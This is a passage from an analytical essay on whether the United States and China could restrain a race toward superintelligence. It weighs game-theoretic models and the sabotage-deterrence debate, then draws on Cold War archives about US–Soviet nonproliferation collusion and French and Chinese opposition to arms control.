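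In the repeated game, the threat that a rival will disable the project lowers p, the chance that a hidden round wins. If p would otherwise be 0.4 and the rival has an even chance of disabling the project first, p falls to 0.2. Restraint then becomes possible again for governments with a discount factor of at least 0.91.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that a government whose AI programme is sabotaged loses no more than if it had given the programme up, so it might as well go ahead with it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that going ahead would leave the government worse off, because it would have to spend heavily on protecting its project and would face increasingly severe responses. This is a fair answer if the rival is prepared to go beyond sabotage, but then the danger of war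 returns.

Critics also doubt that anyone could say when to sabotage a rival's AI project. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, points out that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, a nuclear attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose that the red line for AI be a large fleet of AI systems designing their successors without human help. They add that vague threats can also deter, since no rival has tested the American response by bringing down the country's power grid. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis argues that such a fleet might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, before a rival could react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time at months to years. If Abecassis is right, sabotage would have to come earlier, when a bid for dominance still looked like ordinary AI development.

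Hendrycks and Khoja answer the complaint that sabotage is unlike nuclear retaliation by saying that it was never meant to be retaliation. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison weakens the case for stability, because the United States and China both have nuclear weapons to respond with and Iran had none.

In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney breaks the prediction into three steps, assuming the United States leads. Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence, a 60 percent chance that China will then use sabotage to delay American development by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States will then back down. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25 percent. These estimates are one analyst's judgements,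 but they show that the prediction depends on several uncertain steps.

A government could threaten sabotage and still seek an agreement. Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat of sabotage would push governments towards inspections, because each would want to see what the other was doing. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, would rather start with mutual restraint and making each country harder to hurt.

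### How long a lead would last

In the repeated game, cooperation is hard to sustain mainly because a win is assumed to be permanent. Suppose instead that the winner gets 10 per period only until its rival catches up, after which both race and get 1 per period. For governments with a discount factor of 0.9, the limit on p then depends on how long the lead lasts on average.

| Average length of the lead | Highest p at which restraint lasts |
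|---|---|
| Permanent | 0.20 |
| 10 periods | 0.38 |
| 5 periods | 0.55 |
| 2 periods | No limit |

A lead of two periods would not tempt these governments even if one hidden round were certain to produce it. If a period is six months, that lead is one year, longer than China's average lag of seven months and the even shorter lag of open-weight models. Theft could shorten the lag further. Miles Brundage writes in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that leading AI companies cannot yet stop skilled government hackers from stealing their technology.

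But followers have kept up partly because leaders let them. A country seeking dominance could stop its companies from publishing models and keep its best ones secret. A copied model is also worth less to a country with few chips. Delaney notes that China might be unable to compete even if it had the same models as the United States, because it could run fewer copies.

AI that speeds up AI research is the strongest reason to think that the future will differ from the past. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that even a tenfold increase in speed would fit a decade of progress into a year. Suppose American companies automate their research seven months before Chinese companies do, and then work ten times as fast. By the time the Chinese companies reach the same point, the Americans have made 70 months of progress at the old pace. The lag is still seven months, but the gap in capability is ten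 times as large. That larger gap might give the leader time to act before the follower caught up. If progress soon levelled off, for lack of chips or because experiments take time, the gap would close again.

A large technical lead might not bring dominance. James Fearon argues in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that AGI would not let a country destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike, or defend itself perfectly against them. The attacker could not test such a strike in realistic conditions, and the rival could use decoys, move its weapons and keep its command systems off networks. Superior AI might then bring wealth and influence, but not the power to conquer China or the United States. That would make the prize smaller than many race arguments assume.

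Experience so far suggests that leads are short, but during this period followers could learn from published models and AI had not taken over AI research. This experience therefore cannot show that p is low for a future secret project.

### What the two governments appear to believe

Karl Mueller, another contributor to that volume, points out that leaders will act on what they believe about AGI, even if they are wrong. The evidence about American beliefs is mixed. Katzke and Futerman report that in November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI first. They add that most American politicians at the time wanted a general technological lead, which does not require a race to superintelligence. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a mid-2025 essay in the Cairo Review, describes American officials as convinced that the first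 country to reach AGI will gain a decisive advantage. Its author opposes the American chip controls and quotes no official who states this belief explicitly.

The White House titled its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, but the plan also endorsed open-weight models, as Sarah Kreps notes in her chapter of the RAND volume. A government convinced that a small lead would decide everything would have good reason to discourage American companies from releasing their models' weights publicly.

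There is less evidence that Chinese leaders expect the winner to take all. Delaney finds that a larger number of influential people in China than in the United States doubt that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. Abraham and colleagues suggest that China may care more about putting AI to wide use than about building the most advanced models. Xi Jinping has spoken of the risk of losing control of AI, and in November 2026 an essay in the Communist Party journal Qiushi warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. These statements show concern about AI's dangers but give little indication of what Chinese leaders think the winner would gain.

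The two governments may therefore estimate p very differently. An agreement would have to satisfy the government with the higher estimate, and each would also have to guess the other's. If American officials assume that Beijing sees the same prize they do, they will expect it to cheat even if Chinese leaders think a lasting win is unlikely.

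## Archives: US–Soviet cooperation against new nuclear states

The closest historical case of a two-holder arrangement is the cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union against new nuclear states. From the mid-1960s the two countries drafted a treaty together, coordinated their nuclear exports and at least once shared intelligence about another country's plans, while each prepared for nuclear war with the other. Historians have reconstructed much of this from declassified records, most of them American, so Soviet motives are harder to establish.

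### Why enemies would collude

*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman 2015) argues that the NPT was both a grand bargain, which most states joined willingly, and a cartel, in which the nuclear powers forced an unequal rule on everyone else, and that neither could have worked without the other. Scholars have usually explained the treaty as one or the other.

They argue that most states would rather live without nuclear weapons among neighbours who also have none than in a world where many countries have them, and will abstain as long as they expect others to. A few states want the bomb regardless, and if nobody stops them, their neighbours lose their reason to abstain.

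Neither superpower could coerce would-be nuclear states alone. If Washington had cut off aid to an ally that wanted the bomb, Moscow could have offered that country protection or technology and won it over from the United States. In her discussion of the article, the political scientist Julia Macdonald notes that the superpowers colluded partly to share the burden of enforcement and partly to avoid this kind of exploitation (Maddux and Macdonald, *Article Review Forum 68*, 2017).

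Coercion was worthwhile for the two superpowers only because few states needed coercing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each superpower gains 60 from a world with few nuclear states, and that forcing one determined state to give up its programme involves a loss of 12. A superpower acting alone could coerce at most five states without losing more than it gained. Two superpowers that split the losses equally could coerce ten. If 30 states were determined to have the bomb, each superpower would lose 180 to gain 60, so coercing them all would not be worthwhile even with perfect cooperation.

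Coe and Vaynman argue that the superpowers could have pushed for a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in the 1950s, but that each expected to gain by helping selected allies. Moscow gave China technical help, and Washington helped Britain. Allies with nuclear ambitions then became harder to manage. China quarrelled openly with Moscow, and France, which tested its first bomb in 1960, defied Washington inside NATO. In their account, this experience persuaded both superpowers that stopping further spread was worth the sacrifices. They call the result collusion because the superpowers reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and made other states bear the burden.

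Coe and Vaynman also compiled data on how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join the treaty or broke it. They find support for their theory and conclude that the treaty and its enforcement substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, which earlier studies had doubted. The reactions are good evidence that the superpowers tried to stop the spread, but weaker evidence that they succeeded, since some of the states that gave up might have done so anyway.

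### What it took to win over each state

Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, modelled how much the nuclear powers would have to offer each state. Two neighbours are rivals. If both abstain, each gets 0, and if both build the bomb, each gets −c, where c is the cost of building it. If only one builds it, that country gets z − c and its neighbour gets −z, where z measures how intense the rivalry is. The nuclear powers offer a reward a for joining the treaty. They threaten a penalty d for staying out and a penalty s for joining and then cheating, but they fail to catch a cheat with probability q. A state will join and comply if

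a ≥ z − c − d and a ≥ (z − c)/(1 − q) − s.

A state with z = 10, c = 4, d = 2 and q = 0.25 needs a reward of at least 4 to join. With that reward, a penalty of 4 is enough to deter it from cheating. If inspectors miss half of all cheating, the penalty has to be 8. If the cost of building the bomb falls from 4 to 1, the reward has to rise from 4 to 7. By the same logic, third states would need larger rewards to join an AI agreement as AI development became cheaper for them.

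A treaty offers every member the same terms, so terms generous enough for the most reluctant state would give all the others more than they needed to join. Separate deals avoid this, but each takes time and effort to negotiate. Verdier concludes that the nuclear powers did best by offering the treaty alone to states that would give up little by complying, adding private inducements for those that would give up a moderate amount, and excluding and punishing those that would give up a lot.

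Mexico, Peru, Senegal and Morocco joined quickly on the treaty's terms alone. Sweden had the means to build a bomb. Its prime minister, Tage Erlander, told the Americans in 1963 that Sweden did not want one, but that much depended on whether West Germany got one. Sweden later joined too, as Coe and Vaynman would expect of the willing majority of states.

South Korea needed a separate deal. When it planned to buy a French plant for separating plutonium, Washington threatened to stop supplying fuel and equipment for a reactor under construction, and promised to keep American troops in the country. South Korea gave up the purchase. Brazil, Argentina and South Africa stayed outside the treaty for decades, and India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined. Verdier finds the same sorting in statistics on when countries ratified the treaty.

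The treaty's main reward, access to civilian nuclear technology, was weaker than the model implies. In Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues' *Forum, No. 8* (2015), Vaynman reviews research by Dane Swango, who points out that the United States already supplied such technology and could keep supplying it to states outside the treaty. The offer also appealed most to countries without a nuclear industry, which Washington feared least. Access to American or Chinese AI models would have the same weakness, because companies already sell it almost everywhere. It would reward abstaining only if the holders of those models denied it to states that refused to abstain.

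Verdier assumes that the nuclear powers know how much each state wants the bomb, but in practice states could exaggerate. Volpe (2018) recounts that Australia, West Germany, Italy and South Korea pressed Washington for military help or firmer defence commitments by raising the prospect of a bomb, and that Japan bargained for the return of Okinawa. The CIA expected more such bargaining. Under an AI agreement that gave reluctant states extra rewards, South Korea or France might start a national project mainly to be rewarded for stopping it.

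Verdier also treats the nuclear powers as a single player, which leaves open whether two rivals would actually act together.

### China and West Germany

The first US attempt to enlist the Soviet Union against a new nuclear state concerned China, and it failed. The Soviet Union had helped China begin its programme but had withdrawn its experts by mid-1960. American analysts could follow some of the work through aerial photographs. *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 13–2–63*, an American assessment of July 1963, describes photographs from September 1959 of a uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou. The exterior of its main building was largely finished, but it had no power supply.

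Documents released by the National Security Archive (2001) show that President Kennedy's advisers discussed bombing China's nuclear sites or sending covert raiding parties. Burr and Richelson's *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* reports that William Foster, the head of the US arms control agency, told a historian in 1964 that Kennedy had been willing to consider "politically dangerous moves" against the programme.

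In July 1963 Kennedy sent the diplomat Averell Harriman to Moscow to negotiate a ban on most nuclear tests, and asked him to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against China's programme or accept American action. Historians disagree about whether Kennedy was considering an attack. According to the National Security Archive's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014), Khrushchev would not even admit to being worried. Four years later Reuters' *China's Nuclear Plants* reported a former congressman's claim that Moscow had answered a discreet American proposal with a flat "no". His source was an unnamed official, so the claim adds little to what Harriman himself reported by telegram.

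Khrushchev probably had more to lose than Kennedy. Chinese and Soviet delegates were meeting in Moscow that same month to try to settle their quarrel, and joining the Americans in an attack on a communist country would have confirmed Beijing's worst accusations. Washington's enthusiasm also faded. A State Department study of October 1963 found that a nuclear-armed China would require no change in American policy, and The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) credits the study with considerable influence. China tested its first bomb a year later.

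The superpowers did much better over West Germany. Washington had proposed a multilateral force, a fleet of missile ships with nuclear weapons and crews from several NATO countries, partly to give the West Germans a say in nuclear matters. Moscow saw this as a German route to the bomb. President Johnson stopped pressing for the fleet in late 1964, and the plan was abandoned over the next two years. According to Foster, Kennedy had already been willing to sacrifice it.

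On 24 August 1967 the two governments presented identical drafts of the NPT to the disarmament conference in Geneva. They left the article on inspections blank because they had not yet agreed on it. They had already settled the harder question of what nuclear powers could share with their allies. The United States could keep its weapons in Western Europe, but could not give its allies control of them.

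Washington had dropped the fleet to get this agreement, and Moscow had accepted American nuclear weapons close to its borders. The burden fell on West Germany, where former chancellor Konrad Adenauer called the treaty a "death sentence" for his country, according to American Affairs. West Germany still signed in 1969 because it depended on American troops for its defence and could not turn to Moscow instead. France and China, which both had the bomb and no longer took orders from a superpower, stayed out until 1992.

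### Export controls and a test site in the Kalahari

India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, using technology that foreign suppliers had provided for peaceful purposes. The next year the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Japan and Canada formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on common export limits. The group was close to a cartel in the ordinary sense, since its members competed for the same customers.

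In Vaynman's account, the Soviet Union supported the group from early on. Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, complained that America's Western European allies had been the "most troublesome". France hesitated to join and would not agree to sell only to countries that accepted inspection of all their nuclear facilities. West Germany had a contract to sell reactors to Brazil, along with the means to enrich uranium and separate plutonium. It kept the contract despite American pressure, but the project slowed and the most sensitive parts never went ahead as planned.

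The American and Soviet governments could agree because neither depended much on nuclear exports to the countries in dispute, while French and German companies did. The Nuclear Suppliers Group stopped meeting in 1978 and did not meet again until 1991. Britain had known since 1976 that Pakistan was buying equipment not covered by export controls for its nuclear programme, but while the group was inactive it had no forum for organising a joint response.

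Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, argues that the superpowers limited the spread of nuclear weapons largely by stopping competition among suppliers, which let buyers play sellers off against each other. A review of the article for H-Diplo/ISSF offers a simpler explanation, that suppliers learned from India's test how dangerous their exports were. The two explanations are hard to separate, because the test came just before the controls. The difference matters for AI, because if suppliers restrict exports only after a shock, the United States and China may not agree on controls until a third state has already done something alarming.

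In August 1977 the Soviet government told the Carter administration that South Africa appeared to be preparing a nuclear test in the Kalahari desert. American satellites confirmed that there was a test site. The United States, Britain, France and West Germany put pressure on South Africa, and within weeks it promised not to test.

Moscow's warning shows that rivals can share intelligence when it suits both of them, but Moscow gave up very little by issuing it. South Africa's government was fiercely anti-communist and was fighting Soviet-backed forces in Angola, so exposing its plans also embarrassed the West. The pressure stopped the test, but the programme continued. South Africa secretly built six bombs, then dismantled them and joined the NPT in 1991.

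### Israel, India and Pakistan

The theory fits less well with three countries that built nuclear weapons and kept them. In July 1963 Kennedy warned the Israeli prime minister, Levi Eshkol, that American support would be "seriously jeopardized" without regular inspections of Israel's reactor (The Times of Israel, *Kennedy warned Eshkol US support was 'jeopardized' without nuclear inspections*). Israel built the weapons anyway. In 1969 President Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir privately agreed that Israel would neither test a bomb nor announce that it had one.

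Moscow made a similar allowance for India. In 1967 and 1968 Indian criticism of the NPT annoyed Soviet diplomats, mainly because it might encourage the West Germans to refuse to sign as well. By the time India tested a nuclear device in 1974, West Germany had signed, and Moscow did not criticise the test. A nuclear India could also help to balance China.

The United States opposed Pakistan's nuclear programme until the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979 and the United States needed Pakistan's help. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, said at the time that the United States still objected to the programme but would "set that aside for the time being". Verdier's model predicts punishment for states that were too expensive to win over, but Pakistan received billions of dollars in American aid during the 1980s, and Israel received American fighter aircraft.

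Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller, political scientists whose work Maddux and Macdonald also cover, argue that the United States never gave up on nonproliferation in these cases. When it failed to stop a programme, it tried to keep the weapons untested and out of sight so that neighbours would feel less pressure to respond. They find that it made such arrangements with Israel, Pakistan and South Africa. This describes American policy fairly, but it also means that a country could have nuclear weapons if it kept quiet about them and was useful enough to the United States.

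India and Pakistan both benefited from rivalry among larger powers. Moscow tolerated India's bomb partly because of China, and Washington tolerated Pakistan's because of the Soviet Union. An AI agreement could break down in the same way. If Washington saw a South Korean or British frontier project as useful against China, it would have a reason to exempt the project, and Beijing would have the same reason to protect a useful partner.

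### The objection from parity and Germany

In the same forum, the historian Leopoldo Nuti accepts that the superpowers colluded once they had agreed on the treaty's first article, but he doubts that trouble with France and China was the reason. He thinks the main cause was that the Soviet Union was gradually approaching strategic parity, meaning nuclear forces roughly equal to America's, and that both countries were becoming vulnerable as a result.

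As long as the Soviet Union could not easily strike American territory, the United States could share nuclear weapons with its allies at little risk to itself. Once Soviet missiles could reach American cities, a war that an ally started or escalated might destroy those cities. The crises over Berlin and Cuba made this danger plain. Washington then had a strong reason to control all decisions about nuclear war itself, even if its allies resented this.

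Nuti argues that Moscow's main concern was always Germany. He cites research by Balazs Szalontai, who found that a Soviet diplomat at the United Nations had privately said "the treaty is directed against the FRG" (West Germany). The diplomat thought that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension, but that a West German one could lead to a third world war. On this reading, nonproliferation was largely a by-product of a settlement in Europe.

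The events of 1963 support Nuti's argument. Moscow refused to collude with the United States against China, an ally that was defying it and was close to building a bomb, and then made its largest concessions over a country in the other bloc. If trouble with a nuclear-minded ally had motivated Moscow, it should have been most willing to collude against China.

Coe and Vaynman explain the 1970s better. West Germany had signed the treaty by then, yet the United States spent years opposing its allies' nuclear sales to Brazil and South Korea, and the Soviet Union backed the export limits. Neither the German question nor parity explains why the superpowers cared so much about a plutonium plant in South Korea.

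The two accounts are also partly compatible, since an ally that may start a nuclear war is most alarming to its protector when the protector can be hit in return. But Nuti's explanation makes the Cold War record less encouraging for AI. If the superpowers colluded because experience had taught them that the spread of a dangerous technology was bad for both, Washington and Beijing could learn the same lesson. The circumstances may not recur, however, if the superpowers colluded because of divided Germany.

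### How far the conditions hold for Washington and Beijing

Both superpowers had considerable control over the states they wanted to restrain. Moscow dominated Eastern Europe. Washington persuaded its allies to accept American protection instead of building their own bombs. Chatham House's *Why America may be triggering a new era of nuclear proliferation* (2025) describes how the United States stationed nuclear weapons on its allies' territory and certified their pilots to deliver them. When South Korea and Taiwan tried to build their own weapons, Washington pressured them into stopping.

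China has no comparable bloc of countries with advanced AI industries. All eight notable models that Stanford HAI counted in third states for 2025 came from American allies: South Korea, France, Canada and Britain. The situation in the early 1960s was fairly similar. According to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs (2021), American intelligence officials then expected 10 to 15 nuclear powers by the mid-1970s, with Australia, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the likely newcomers. Most of the work of restraining them fell to Washington, while Moscow mostly had to avoid interfering.

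But in return Moscow got a West Germany without nuclear weapons, which it badly wanted. Beijing would gain less from a South Korea without frontier AI, because a South Korean model would add little to the danger China already faces from American ones. Beijing could also easily undercut the arrangement by letting Chinese companies publish open-weight models or sell chips to states that Washington was trying to restrain.

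American influence over allies has also weakened. Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023), in *The End of Inhibition*, argue that US nonproliferation policy is becoming less effective because the conditions behind its earlier success are declining. Chevreuil (2026), in *Friendly Proliferation*, writes that Washington began reexamining the old exchange of protection for nuclear restraint under the first Trump administration. An ally that doubts an American promise to defend it has little reason to rely on a promise of access to American AI.

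The nuclear facilities that mattered in the Cold War were large enough to find, and so are large data centres. But images taken from above may not show what a facility is being used for. American analysts expected China's first bomb to use plutonium, for example, but it used enriched uranium from the Lanzhou plant. Similarly, a satellite can show a data centre's size and power supply but not what its owner is training.

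The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, so the two are not at rough parity if parity means equal capability. But Nuti's argument depends more on vulnerability than on equal numbers. In 1962 the Soviet Union had far fewer missiles than the United States but could still do terrible damage. Chinese AI would have a similar effect on American policy if it could do serious harm despite the American lead, for instance through cyberattacks. So far American leaders have treated that lead mainly as something to preserve.

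China's record on North Korea offers some encouragement. Petrovics (2026), in the Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, recounts that China helped negotiate with North Korea and impose UN sanctions on its nuclear programme, although it resisted measures that might bring down the North Korean government. From 2018 it called for sanctions relief and blocked new measures. China was therefore willing to join the United States against a third state, even a neighbour it had long supported, but not to keep doing so as relations worsened.

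Petrovics is more hopeful, noting that Washington and Moscow concluded eight bilateral arms control agreements between 1963 and 2010, some of them at times of high tension. That count doesn't show how often hostility prevented an agreement, as it may have in 1963. Petrovics also suggests that America's lead in AI could persuade Russia and China to accept nuclear limits. But the same lead would make China harder to persuade to join an agreement on AI itself, because China would be helping to preserve that lead.

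A nuclear-armed West Germany would have alarmed Moscow and, eventually, Washington. No third state today alarms both Washington and Beijing in the same way. The nearest equivalent may be an open-weight model that criminals or terrorists could use against either country. Such a model would give the two governments a shared reason to act, but they would mainly have to stop their own companies from publishing models, since those companies build most of the ones capable of such harm.

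## Archives: France and China against US–Soviet arms control

France and China were the most vocal critics of US–Soviet arms control. Both refused to sign the 1963 test ban and the 1968 NPT, though both joined the NPT in 1992. Each accused Washington and Moscow of seeking a condominium, or joint rule over everyone else. Other countries could make the same accusation about a US–China AI agreement, and Beijing would then have to defend the kind of arrangement it once attacked.

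### The refusals of 1963 and 1968

In July 1963 American, British and Soviet negotiators agreed in Moscow to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. France had exploded its first bomb three years earlier, and China was 15 months away from its own.

The French president, Charles de Gaulle, was already boycotting the main disarmament talks, held by the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament. The committee had met in Geneva since March 1962 with the United States and the Soviet Union as permanent co-chairmen, and France never took its seat. When the committee reconvened at the end of July 1963, the Romanian delegate chairing the meeting welcomed the test ban as an event "of outstanding significance".

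That same week de Gaulle announced that France would not sign. Time's *Cold War* quotes him as saying that the treaty could not inconvenience anybody, "and in any case, not us". He proposed a four-power conference on dismantling the missiles and aircraft that carry nuclear weapons. The CIA's *Survey of Communist Bloc Broadcasts* (1963) records that on 31 July the Chinese government declared it unthinkable to join "this dirty fraud". Like France, China proposed going further than the treaty. In a letter printed in Peking Review (1963), Premier Zhou Enlai invited every head of government to a conference on destroying all nuclear weapons. The first steps would include closing all foreign military bases and ending all tests, including underground ones.

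More than 100 states signed the test ban within a few months. A French deputy told the Assemblée nationale he regretted that France was the only great power besides communist China outside the treaty, though he granted that it helped confirm the superiority of the two largest powers.

When the UN General Assembly endorsed the NPT in June 1968, France abstained, but its delegate promised that France would behave exactly like the states that joined. That month the CIA (1968) circulated an assessment, apparently of Soviet origin, that France would stay out of the treaty but support its aim. China made no such promise, and the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily called the NPT a "thoroughly unequal treaty" in an article that Peking Review (1968) published in English.

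France's promise was weaker than it sounded. Besides the plutonium plant for South Korea, French companies agreed in the 1970s to sell one to Pakistan. The NPT would have permitted both sales under international inspection, and only American pressure stopped them. China's conduct was worse. American officials concluded in the 1980s that it had helped Pakistan design a bomb.

### A say in the rules

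De Gaulle objected to the way the great powers negotiated as well as to what they agreed. In July 1963, discussing a proposed nonaggression pact between the two Cold War alliances, he said that France would not subscribe to an arrangement made "above her head". He recalled the Yalta conference of 1945, where American, Soviet and British leaders had discussed the future of Europe without France. He had the same complaint about arms control.

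China made this point to Moscow before the test ban existed. *Brief Analysis of the propagandist statements on disarmament and nuclear-free zone* (Sinha, 1964), an Indian foreign ministry paper, quotes Chinese memoranda warning the Soviet government not to "act for China" by accepting an obligation not to make nuclear weapons. In 1968 People's Daily illustrated the inequality with a proverb about magistrates who may burn down houses while common people may not even light lamps.

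Unlike Paris, Beijing also faced a rival government, in Taiwan, that most Western governments still recognised as the government of China. Kulacki (2016) points out that the leaders in Beijing had no part in the NPT negotiations. Taiwan signed the test ban in August 1963. In an editorial quoted in *Communist China's Attitude Towards Nuclear Tests* (1965), *People's Daily* then argued that Beijing would have fallen into a "two Chinas" trap if it had signed too.

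Changes in procedure can partly meet this objection. A 1978 reform ended the permanent US–Soviet chairmanship of the Geneva talks. France took its seat in 1979 and China in 1980, although both still rejected the NPT. Washington and Beijing could likewise let other governments help draft an AI agreement and run its institutions, but that would not satisfy a government that objects to the privilege itself.

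### Protection by someone else

De Gaulle argued that France needed its own bomb because it could not be sure of American protection. *Conférence de presse de Charles De Gaulle*, a radio report by Courrière (1963), includes his January 1963 response to an offer of American Polaris missiles for a joint NATO force. He said that now that Soviet weapons could reach American cities, nobody in America could say whether, when or how far the United States would use its nuclear weapons to defend Europe. He called American weapons the essential guarantee of world peace and praised Kennedy's resolve over Cuba, but he would not let France depend on those weapons alone.

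The French strategist Pierre Gallois had argued, in Air & Space Forces Magazine's summary, that no aggressor would believe a country would risk nuclear destruction for a protégé, so every leading state needed its own bomb. An example with invented numbers shows how a small arsenal could deter an attack that a much larger one would not. Suppose Moscow would gain 40 by seizing France. The United States could inflict damage of 1,000 in return, but Moscow puts the chance that it would do so at 3 percent, so the expected loss is 30, less than the gain. France could inflict only 100, but Moscow puts the chance at 50 percent, so the expected loss is 50, enough to deter the attack.

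China had been under Soviet protection and distrusted it just as much. At a conference in Hiroshima in August 1963, a Soviet delegate claimed that his country's nuclear weapons had repeatedly saved China from attack. According to the CIA's monitors, his Chinese counterpart called this an insult and accused Moscow of arming another country against China. In 1968 the nuclear powers offered assurances of help to states that joined the NPT. People's Daily called the offer a trick to turn those states into "protectorates".

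A government offered access to American or Chinese AI could reason as de Gaulle did, and prefer a weaker model that nobody abroad could switch off. But his argument depended on the fact that a few nuclear bombs can destroy several cities even if the enemy has thousands. A weak AI model may give little protection against a stronger one, for example in defending computer networks, so a third state that chose independence could end up less secure.

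### Rules that spared their authors

Both governments complained that the treaties restricted everyone except the states that wrote them. In March 1963 the French Foreign Ministry (1963) argued that ending tests was not really disarmament because it removed no bombs from existing stockpiles. De Gaulle had joked in January that the United States and the Soviet Union usually talked of suspending tests after completing a large series.

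Zhou made this argument most fully to Kenyan visitors, in a conversation published by the Wilson Center as *Zhou Enlai's Discussion with a Kenyan African National Federation Delegation* (1963). The three nuclear powers, he said, had stopped testing in the atmosphere because they already had the data they needed. They could still make, store and use nuclear weapons and test them underground, and the United States had carried out three underground tests since signing. If a country without nuclear weapons signed the treaty, he argued, it gave up its chance to develop them and remained just as exposed to attack.

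China repeated the charge after its first test, in the *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964). There, China promised never to use nuclear weapons first and asked why other countries should trust powers that would not even promise not to use theirs. People's Daily made a similar complaint about the NPT, which contains no promise by the nuclear powers not to use nuclear weapons against states without them.

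These criticisms were largely accurate. The treaties set no limit on the arsenals of the United States or the Soviet Union, and the Soviet stockpile roughly quadrupled between 1968 and the mid-1980s. A third state could make the same complaint about the privilege version of an AI agreement if the holders promised only to negotiate restraint later.

### What France and China wanted for themselves

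The two governments were also protecting their own weapons programmes. De Gaulle's remark that the test ban would not inconvenience France was misleading, since France had adopted a plan to test in the Pacific and did so in the atmosphere from 1966. In October 1963 the Ministère des Affaires étrangères sent every French embassy its *Dépêche circulaire à tous les postes diplomatiques sur les expériences atomiques françaises* (1963) to prepare them for a campaign against the tests. De Gaulle did not object to nuclear tests in principle. The *Telegram from Maurice Couve de Murville to Hervé Alphand* (1962) shows de Gaulle approving a plan for American tests on Christmas Island while announcing that France would conduct its own.

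In October 1963, China's foreign minister, Chen Yi, told Japanese journalists that China must have modern weapons even if it had to go without trousers, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Bomb for China*. Sinha reports that he also called nuclear weapons the mark of a first-class power. That is hard to reconcile with the official explanation a year later that China was building the bomb to abolish it.

Sinha concluded that China's disarmament proposals were tactical, noting that its calls for nuclear-free zones had not included a promise to give up its own programme. Sinha was not neutral, since India had lost a border war to China in 1962, but China's conduct after its first nuclear test supports his conclusion. In July 1963 China had demanded an end to all tests, including underground tests, but in November 1964, after its own test, People's Daily made clear that China would not join a ban that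 covered them. China could answer that even a complete test ban would leave the American and Soviet stockpiles intact, but it had itself proposed such a ban as a first step.

Both countries had also started their nuclear weapons programmes before the treaties existed. By 1958 Chen Yi was telling German journalists that China would build a bomb. The unfairness of the treaties therefore cannot explain why France and China wanted nuclear weapons, although it gave them respectable reasons to refuse to stop. Their objection could still be correct even if it was self-interested, and many governments with no weapons programme also complained about unequal obligations.

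### How far the collusion charge was true

In August 1963 People's Daily described the test ban as part of a US–Soviet alliance against China, "pure and simple". NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. Rejects China's Collusion Charge* reports that the State Department dismissed such talk as propaganda. Yet only a month earlier Kennedy had sounded out Moscow about action against China's nuclear programme. Beijing was right that Washington wanted to work with Moscow against China, but Moscow had not agreed to do so.

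Washington treated its French ally very differently. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Kennedy* shows that, just before the negotiators initialled the test ban, Kennedy was preparing a letter to de Gaulle that hinted at American nuclear assistance. Time reported that France would have to join some form of shared deterrent in return, and de Gaulle showed no interest. Speaking to the Kenyans, Zhou cited the American offer to France as proof that the ban was meant for some countries and not others. If an AI agreement exempted useful partners, governments without a patron would suspect the same of it.

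### West Germany's objections

West German politicians attacked the NPT almost as fiercely as the French and Chinese did, though their country had no nuclear weapons of its own. In 1967 Chancellor Kurt Georg Kiesinger complained of nuclear complicity between the superpowers. Franz Josef Strauss, his finance minister, compared the treaty to the one imposed on Germany at Versailles in 1919. These objections came partly from national pride, but the politicians also feared that foreign inspectors would steal industrial secrets and that American and British companies, whose governments faced no compulsory inspection, would gain an advantage in selling reactors.

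West Germany used its signature to bargain. It wanted inspections of its industry to go through Euratom, the European atomic energy organisation, and the final text lets states reach inspection agreements as a group. West Germany and Italy also resisted a permanent treaty, and the negotiators settled on a first term of 25 years. West Germany signed in November 1969, after Willy Brandt became chancellor, and ratified only in 1975, once it had an acceptable inspection agreement.

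A dependent ally that was willing to sign thus obtained more changes than France or China, which had little reason to bargain over a treaty they did not intend to join. Third states with strong AI industries might likewise bargain over who inspects their data centres, how inspectors protect trade secrets and how long the agreement lasts. The holders could concede these points without giving up their privilege.

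### Joining as recognised holders

China joined the NPT in March 1992 and France in August. Both had tested nuclear weapons before the treaty's 1967 cut-off, so they qualified as nuclear-weapon states and could join without giving up any weapons.

France and China had both announced in the summer of 1991 that they would join the treaty. With the Cold War over, the charge that the United States and the Soviet Union were ruling jointly had lost most of its force. The discovery of Iraq's secret programme after the Gulf War had shown both governments the dangers of further spread, and China was trying to repair its reputation after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. Membership also gave them a vote in 1995 on whether to extend the treaty, which France campaigned to make permanent. It is hard to say how much each of these reasons counted, but all of them favoured joining once membership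 required so little of either country.

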